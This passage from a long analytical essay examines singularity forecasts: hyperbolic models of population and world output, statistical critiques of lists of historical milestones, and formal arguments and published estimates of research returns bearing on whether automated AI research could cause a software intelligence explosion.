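Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This criticism is fair for the formula but a little harsh for the article, which gave almost exactly the family size that the world has since reached. The article missed that most people would reach that size without a peoplo-stat, though China's one-child policy was a large and coercive exception.

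### When the curve broke

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, eight years after the article appeared, and has since halved, but the population stayed close to the formula for much longer. In the table, the actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer, those for 2000 and 2020 are rounded UN estimates, and the 2023 figure comes from a re-analysis by the physicist Victor Yakovenko.

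| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

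The accelerating growth that the formula assumes had stopped about twenty years before the population fell below the curve. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent in the formula. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9 per cent. In the 1980s the real rate was 1.8 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the formula. Anyone who watched only the total during those twenty years would have thought the forecast was doing well.

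The formula worked best during the fastest population growth in history. The population doubled from 3 billion to 6 billion between 1960 and 1999. Many governments struggled to build enough schools and housing, but civilisation did not collapse.

### Three centuries of hyperbolic growth

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If growth is hyperbolic, this gives a straight line that slopes down to zero, which it reaches in the year when the population would be infinite. He found such a line only for the period from 1700 to 2000.

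| Period | Type of growth | Where the curve leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential | 0.2 billion people today |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Somewhat faster than exponential | 0.8 billion people today, infinity in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | Infinity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | A peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

In the earliest period, the population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. (The abstract gives 2,080, but the calculations use 2,800.) Around 1700 the yearly increase in population quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster and colleagues fitted one curve to two different eras. Yakovenko's date of 2030 is close to theirs because nearly all of the growth happened in the industrial era.

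He expects a peak where the older formula has infinity. To get one, he adds a term to the equation that stops 1/N from reaching zero:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

C is a constant of about 263 billion. The formula fits the recent slowdown well, but it requires the population to peak in exactly the year when the singularity would have occurred, then decline in a mirror image of its rise, dropping to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's main projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. The world also seems to have passed Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion already, four years early and while the population is still growing, although the World Bank figures he uses run slightly below the UN's.

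Yakovenko explains the slowdown by comparing the characteristic time of growth with the length of a human life. In a hyperbolic process, the characteristic time equals the time left until the singularity, so it is 300 years when the singularity is 300 years away. Ten thousand years ago, society changed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. By the late twentieth century, the characteristic time had fallen below the length of a human life. Yakovenko argues that population growth couldn't accelerate much further because people can't live through their lives any faster.

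### From people to output

As families became smaller, people became richer and economic output kept rising, so some researchers looked for the singularity in output. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) analysed world population and output since the year 0, as well as share prices, including a Dow Jones series that others had extended back to 1790. It concluded that all were heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

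The 2052 date is uncertain because when they fitted a simple curve directly, many different dates fitted almost equally well. Their best simple fits gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for another American share index. They arrived at 2052 after adding to the curve waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches. Extra terms like these nearly always improve a fit, particularly with so few data points. For output and share prices, they also fitted the curve to the logarithm of the figures, which implies an even steeper final rise than for population.

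Johansen and Sornette took a singularity to signal "an abrupt transition to a new regime", and didn't expect anything to become infinite. Since population growth had already peaked in about 1970, they suggested that the transition had begun. This makes the forecast hard to test, because explosive growth in 2052 would confirm it, and a slowdown eighty years earlier apparently does too.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, made the most careful attempt. His estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. A hyperbolic curve fits these estimates very well. To account for accidents such as the Black Death, he built a model in which growth tends to accelerate but random shocks push it up or down, and ran it 10,000 times.

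In some runs that began in 10,000 BCE, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it hadn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of the explosion was 1527. In runs that began with the actual economy of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that the economy would never explode was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last number isn't credible, and Roodman doesn't believe it. Both it and the 16-year range are valid only if the model has the right structure. Von Foerster's margin of error had the same weakness. It measured how precisely the data fixed the date if growth continued to be hyperbolic, but didn't account for the possibility that it wouldn't.

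Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given year and checking whether it could predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the model's simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were unexpectedly low. The Industrial Revolution was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. To follow the fitted curve, the world economy would have to reach $500 trillion in 2037. That would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019, but the economy has been growing by around 3 per cent.

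### Guesses about the ancient world

These curves depend on figures for periods when few counts were made. For the time of Christ, von Foerster's formula gives a population of 95 million, Kremer's table gives 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million. Roodman quotes the historians McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, half-jokingly admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

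Estimates of output are worse. DeLong (1998), whose series Johansen and Sornette used, relied on figures for income per person that begin only in 1820. For earlier periods, researchers have to infer income from other evidence. Roodman gets his figure for 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. This is reasonable, since most people were very poor until about 1800. But the ancient part of the output curve is then largely the population curve converted to dollars, so the two curves don't provide independent evidence of hyperbolic growth.

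Data this rough can fit quite different histories. The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has come in a few separate eras, each with its own steady rate. His paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years into hunting, farming and industry. In each era the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred, and each new era's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last.

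On this account, growth within an era is exponential, so it does not reach infinity on any date. But Hanson tentatively suggests that another jump could begin a new era within a century, with the economy doubling in days. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth were a hundred times faster, output would double every ten weeks, leaving governments far less time to react than almost any of the hyperbolic curves does today. However, the evidence for this pattern consists of two transitions and does not explain what would set off a third.

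Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate eras, since both explain why the industrial period has been so short and so fast. The break that Yakovenko found around 1700 and the nineteenth-century surprises that Roodman found seem to deserve more weight than the smoothness of the long curve. Both suggest that something new happened with industry, so Hanson's account of separate eras looks somewhat better. That account also makes history less useful for forecasting, because the growth rate in one era doesn't show people living in it when the next will start.

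### Could AI close the loop again?

In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. The second link stopped holding, which Kremer allowed for in a fuller version of the model. In that version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise in the meantime, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children. One reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought Roodman was making too much of the puzzle, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point.

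Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the missing people. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, which he attributes to falling birth rates. If machines could do people's work, including research, the economy could again turn output into new workers. More capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and put the chance that AI would cause it this century at 10 per cent or more. He also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so.

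In a model by Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, long-run technological growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Technology improves each year by g·p·A^φ, where A is the level of technology, p is the number of researchers, g is a constant and φ is below 1. If the number of researchers is fixed, technology's percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If it grows by n per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ) per cent a year. With φ at 0.5, 1 per cent more researchers each year leads to technological growth of 2 per cent a year. If AI increased the effective number of researchers by 20 per cent a year, technology would eventually grow by 40 per cent a year.

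Growth becomes hyperbolic rather than exponential if better technology also makes the number of researchers grow faster, as happened when farmers with better tools raised more children. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson uses this reasoning to argue that the same theory is consistent with both accelerating growth before 1880 and steady growth since.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that these results are highly sensitive to one parameter, α. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. When α is exactly 1, output grows exponentially. If α is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last and growth slows. If it is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time. No one can measure α well enough to know which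 side of 1 it would be on.

The objection is strong when technology stands still, but weaker when the machines also do research. Suppose that doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 1.87, which corresponds to an α of 0.9, and that the additional research makes all of them 15 per cent more productive. Output then rises by a factor of about 2.15 while the number of machines only doubles, so growth accelerates. The size of the productivity gain is an empirical question. If it were only 5 per cent, output would rise by a factor of about 1.96 and growth would slow.

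AI would also remove the limit that Yakovenko identified. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and be educated, so even in 1968 the human population was on course to double only every 33 years. A factory can make chips much faster than that, and a company can copy a trained model in minutes. But building factories and power stations still takes years, and businesses need time to adopt new inventions. Roodman points out that such delays prevent output from becoming infinite, although it could become enormous.

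The economy could also collapse. When Roodman added natural resources to his model, the exploding economy used them up and output crashed. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, because the people in his model never change their behaviour as the damage mounts. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term rather than the steady growth of the last century.

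The doomsday equation failed because people began having fewer children in the 1960s. A growth loop that runs through machines doesn't depend on how many children people want, but it does depend on investors who expect to make money from the next data centre and on governments that allow it to be built. Investors and governments could also break the loop, but they have competitors to worry about, which parents deciding to have fewer children did not.

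## Lists of historical milestones as evidence of acceleration

Population and output curves cover only the human past, and their early figures are largely guesses. Some researchers have instead looked for acceleration in lists of turning points that run from the origin of life, or even of the galaxy, to the computer. The gaps between entries shrink from billions of years at the start to decades at the end. If they keep shrinking in the same proportion, they reach zero on a definite date.

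### Three lists

The physicist Theodore Modis built the list that later writers have used most. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from 13 sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the dates into periods that grow longer further back in time, and chose the periods so that each contained one cluster of dates. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

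To measure how much each milestone changed the world, Modis defined its importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all his milestones were about equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. The complexity added by the invention of writing, for example, depends only on how soon the next milestone came. A graph of rising complexity therefore shows only that the gaps between milestones are getting shorter.

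In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil published his own milestones, Modis's milestones, and a chart combining fifteen lists. When he plotted each event's age against the time to the next event on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line. He argued that this line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". But two of the fifteen lists were by Modis, who acknowledged that the other sources had influenced his choices. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of failing to check data carefully or estimate uncertainties.

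The Russian physicist Alexander Panov worked separately in Moscow and presented his results in 2003. His 20 "biospheric revolutions" begin with the origin of life and end with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He calculated that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the series would reach its limit in 2004.

### The fitted hyperbolas

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted curves to both lists. Big History is the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous story. Korotayev divided one year by each gap between milestones to get y, the number of milestones per year, and let x be the number of years left until the singularity. He chose the singularity date that gave the best fit. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

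| List | Best-fitting curve | R² | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as Kurzweil used it | y = 2.054 / x^1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov | y = 1.886 / x^1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

Both exponents are close to 1, so the rate roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. The first curve gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century in 1829. For the end of 2026 it gives about one a year, each supposedly as important as the invention of writing or the steam engine.

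Korotayev had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He began to take their lists seriously when he found that the two, who had no sources in common, had produced almost the same equation. Their equations also resemble von Foerster's equation for world population and give nearly the same singularity date, although Korotayev warns that the match in dates is partly coincidence. He was still making the case in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

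The fit is less impressive than it looks, because R² here measures how closely logarithms match. Modis puts the first stone tools 2.2 million years ago and the next milestone, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, about 1.6 million years later. The curve puts that gap at about 1.1 million years, but this error of half a million years hardly affects R² because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years.

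The estimated date of the singularity also depends on very few entries. An event two million years ago fits a singularity in 2029 almost as well as one in 2129, so only entries from the last few centuries can determine the date. Modis added his own list partly because most of the others neglected the twentieth century, but each of his milestones from the last hundred years rests on a single entry. Panov's and Korotayev's methods give dates 23 years apart for the same list.

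### A list that always ends today

Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is 90 per cent of its age. After the event of a billion years ago, for example, the next comes 900 million years later, and after the event of a hundred years ago, the next comes 90 years later. The rate is therefore

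y = 1 / (0.9x) = 1.11 / x

where x is the event's age. This is a perfect hyperbola with an R² of exactly 1, and it reaches infinity when x is zero, on the day the person drew up the list. Someone who followed the same recipe in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. The events themselves don't matter at all.

If each event is half as old as the one before, the gap is half the age and the equation becomes y = 2/x. Korotayev's equation is almost the same, so each of his milestones is roughly half as far from the end date as the last.

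Ordinary memory and record-keeping can make invention appear to accelerate on a list of milestones. Suppose people have made one important invention every 50 years for the past 10,000 years. A chronicler lists all the inventions from about a century ago, one in ten from a thousand years ago, and one in a hundred from ten thousand years ago. The gaps on the list are then about 50, 500 and 5,000 years, although the pace of invention never changed.

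The layout of a list can also determine the gaps between its milestones. One of Modis's sources was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses 15 billion years into one year, so that a second represents about 475 years. Sagan's last five entries are 1,900, 1,400, 1,000, 500 and 0 years old, or about one per calendar second. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling the slots in his calendar.

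This weakens Korotayev's argument from independent lists, because using separate sources prevents copying but doesn't remove a shared point of view. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Panov has seven, and few of them match. Two samples of a real acceleration could produce the same curve from different events, but so could two people who look back from the same date and list fewer events the further back they go.

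In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum noted that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil objected that extending a line on a logarithmic time axis is invalid, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. If he is right, the chart can't predict when the singularity will happen.

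The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the criticism further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in that year. This would happen with a list that includes fewer events the further back it goes. If the hyperbola were real, though, a good list made in 1800 should already have pointed to a singularity near 2029.

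Comparing forecasts from different years is therefore a useful test, and Korotayev mentions several. In 1909, Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921, though another version of his calculation gave 2025. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981, and Panov presented his date of 2004 in 2003. Most of these dates are close to the time of writing, as we would expect from the bias, but the methods differ too much for a firm conclusion.

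Korotayev's own dates for the singularity are more than 20 years later than the lists he used, which seems to count against this explanation, but the date from Modis's list is later partly because of a slowdown at the end of the list. The last two gaps on that list are 50 and 45 years. If the gaps had kept halving up to 2000, they would have been about 50 and 25. The curve can fit the longer final gap only by moving the singularity further into the future.

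Other evidence supports acceleration despite these problems with the lists. Archaeologists have found that stone hand axes barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, which can't be explained by faulty memory. Kremer's comparison of isolated societies is also evidence that larger populations invent faster. But the lists can't establish the shape of the acceleration or when it would end.

### What an unbiased list would need

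The makers of a better list would write down a rule for inclusion before looking at any dates. They might, for example, count every invention that at least doubled the energy available to its users. The judges would assess each event without knowing when it happened, and historians would search every period equally hard. They would also have to allow for lost evidence, since stone tools survive much better than rope or boats. The list would stop several decades before the present, because people need time to find out which inventions mattered.

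Even with a good list, someone would have to choose what to measure. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Huebner measured innovation relative to population, so the total number of inventions a year could have kept rising. The total matters more to a regulator, because someone has to deal with each new technology however many people it took to invent it.

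### Modis's S-shaped curve

Modis doesn't think his milestones lead to a singularity. In 2002 he fitted two curves to them. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so the gaps shrink by the same factor and all future milestones arrive within 26 years. This curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic when plotted against time. On the logistic, or S-shaped, curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next milestones come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

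Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted better and because an infinite amount of change by 2026 seemed absurd. It reached a confidence level of 70 per cent, against 30 for the exponential. These figures show how often random errors alone would produce a fit at least as bad, not the odds that each curve is right. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when the figure is below about 5 per cent, so the data ruled out neither. When Modis tried his method on a separate list of 13 events, the peak moved to about 1860. He called this good agreement, and it is on the scale of the universe's history, but it is of little use for planning the next few decades.

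In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. This is evidence against the curve, but the result depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. A defender might propose the smartphone as the 2008 milestone.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list of 14 human milestones, beginning with fire and ending with AI. Modis dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast in his update. The new curve peaks in the early twenty-first century and puts the next milestone at around 2050. To explain why complexity might fall, he compares society to cream mixing into coffee, which is easy to describe before the mixing starts and after it finishes, but not in between.

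The comparison makes a decline conceivable, but the list doesn't show one. The most recent gap, 28 years from the internet to AI, is the shortest, and the whole downward half of the curve is extrapolation. The assumption that the milestones are equally important is also doubtful for the latest entry, because *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates AI as comparable in importance to the internet, and nobody can check that yet.

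If Modis is right, major milestones will come at least 25 years apart, which gives institutions a reasonable chance to adjust between them. He still considers the peak in complexity precarious, because each new connection can spread a failure further, and he suspects that societies may do worse once complexity declines. He suggests flattening the complexity curve through simpler living and lower consumption. The period around the peak could be a disruptive singularity if institutions adapt too slowly.

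### An inflection or a fork

Korotayev's hyperbola is much more alarming if taken literally, though he rejects that reading. The gap between milestones would be about half the time left before the singularity, so a legislature that needs ten years to respond to each milestone would have fallen behind in 2009, and one that needs a single year would fall behind in 2027. Korotayev instead sees the singularity date as a sign of an inflection, where change stops accelerating and starts to slow. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, as it did for world population, and cites research suggesting that economic and technological growth have slowed in recent decades.

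A hyperbola has no inflection point, so this reading relies on the population and growth figures, not the milestones. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because change is fastest at the inflection point. Korotayev quotes the physicist David LePoire, who points out that on a logistic curve only half the discoveries have been made by that point.

LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* is named after early nuclear experiments in which scientists brought pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared. Two accidents released lethal radiation. LePoire thinks society may be experimenting in a similar way with the speed of change. Companies deploy technology before anyone has tested it at scale, as with just-in-time supply chains, which failed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Skills go out of date, and the first benefits go to those who can afford them. After an inflection,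 when change begins to slow, progress would continue with less of this strain, so the main task would be to get through the fastest years without irreversible damage.

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, interprets similar calculations as a "polyfurcation" around the middle of the century, a point where history could take several very different paths. On this view, a few decisions could matter enormously. Korotayev objects that the calculations don't point to mid-century, since Panov's own date was 2004. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, report that researchers still disagree about whether change will accelerate, slow down, level off or collapse. The milestones can't settle this disagreement because they all come before the date in question.

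### One singularity or several

*How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* (Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, 2011) studies profound social changes over shorter periods than the cosmic lists cover, some driven by technology and others by people in different ways. Modis cites the paper to support his view that complexity will eventually decline.

If farming and industry each brought a singularity, the next one would not be unique, and historians could study how earlier societies coped. Humanity survived both, which is mildly encouraging, but those changes took generations or longer, and nobody then had weapons that could kill most of the world's population. Lists of milestones are also unavoidably biased, because nobody would be left to record a singularity that killed everyone. Boyer's list ended with humans devastating other species and the environment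 and then disappearing, but Modis left out both entries because they lay in the future.

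## The intelligence explosion as a formal claim

In an intelligence explosion, change would accelerate because AI improves AI. A list of milestones can suggest that change is accelerating, but not why or whether the acceleration will continue. The claim that AI could set off an intelligence explosion is narrower than the claim of a disruptive singularity, since it concerns one technology and does not address whether institutions could cope. It is also precise enough for critics to challenge step by step, and researchers have begun to measure some of the quantities it depends on.

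### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

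Good's definition supports only one round of improvement. If people have built the best machine they can, and it designs machines better than they do, it can build something better than itself. It doesn't follow that the next machine will improve on its maker by as much, or that the improvements will come quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good only implied that the process repeats.

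The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
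2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ unless something prevents it, such as war, shortages or a decision not to build such machines. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

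To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. He added that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate. Progress in AI since 2010 has made this premise much easier to accept.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't extend that method to create a far more intelligent child. Chalmers expected AI to come from a method that engineers could extend, such as machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following handwritten rules. Engineers could then use more data and faster computers, or improve the learning algorithm.

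Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disputes the last of these in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn it. People find it easier to get better at chess than to get better at learning in general, and programs that recognised speech well did nothing to improve the algorithms behind them. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it is less accurate now, because AI systems have since found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation of neural networks, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The objection never seriously threatened the second premise, since human engineers could make the improvements at that stage.

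The third premise holds only if the machines keep improving one another. Chalmers supported the premise with his proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine could build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor would be more than ten times as intelligent as the original.

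Chalmers offered thin evidence for the thesis. He noted that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small, but that Turing could design a computer and the average person could design hardly anything like it. David Thorstad replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which Riley Harris summarises, that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point. The argument needs it to hold at every step. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the first computer.

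Walsh shows how the series could fail. Suppose a machine's first improvement raises its intelligence from 1 to 1.5, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. Its intelligence then rises to 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The machine could improve itself forever without doubling its original intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky restated the problem in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether that return shrinks as the machine improves. If the returns hold up, each improvement lets the machine invest more intelligence in the next. If they shrink quickly enough, the process dies out, as in Walsh's example.

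Yudkowsky looked for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. If extra intelligence had soon stopped being useful, natural selection would have stopped enlarging the brain. This is decent evidence that more intelligence remains useful well beyond an ape's level. But evolution selects for surviving offspring, and none of our ancestors redesigned their own brains, so we can learn little from it about the return on such redesign.

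This evidence was too indirect for Yudkowsky to be precise about speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, quote him as expecting an explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds". A government might be able to respond usefully if it had a few years, but not if it had only seconds.

### A model of the loop

More recent work tries to measure the returns, mostly for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays the same. New chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can start using better software almost at once.

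The model applies Charles Jones's equation for technological growth to AI software. Let S be the efficiency of the software and L the amount of research labour:

dS/dt = c · L^λ · S^(1−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles the pace of progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. As in Jones's original, the percentage growth rate falls if L is fixed.

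Once AI can do all the research, L is no longer fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises with S only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 2, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of only 1.41 to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long.

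The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel.

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

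At r = 2, the infinite series of doublings would end after about 41 months, and at r = 1.2 after about 110 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and as with the doomsday equation for population, real limits would stop it before then. A fixed set of chips can run only a limited number of calculations a second, and every algorithm needs some calculation to do a given job. As software approached the best possible efficiency, r would fall towards zero, and the explosion would end once r fell to 1.

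An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a calm transition. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month because so many AI researchers are suddenly available. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

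### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published on the subject. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

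These figures leave out some improvements, such as better ways of adapting a model after its main training. They also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, which must have helped them find better algorithms. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson guess that r would be between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI can do all AI research, the supply of chips stays fixed and nobody steps in to slow it down.

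Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because there are no additional chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with new scales of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before AI takes over the research. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

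Small changes to this chain would reverse the conclusion. For example, the calculation doubles the figure for capability, a compromise between experiments on small AI systems, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, r would be almost exactly 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

The newest overview, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses estimates of r for three areas of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by the Epoch researchers Ho and Whitfill. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and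 only the last excludes values below 1. The overview does not independently confirm the earlier work, because it also relies on Epoch's estimates and Davidson is one of its authors.

From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Their calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

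That calculation uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by more than 2.6. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own point that additional researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, and with a λ of 0.6, about three years. On the other hand, they start from today's pace of progress, although they estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If so, progress would jump as soon as AI could do all the work, before any acceleration began.

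Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Researchers and computing power increased together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort and could bias r in either direction. Economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an explosion would be.

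### How big would it be?

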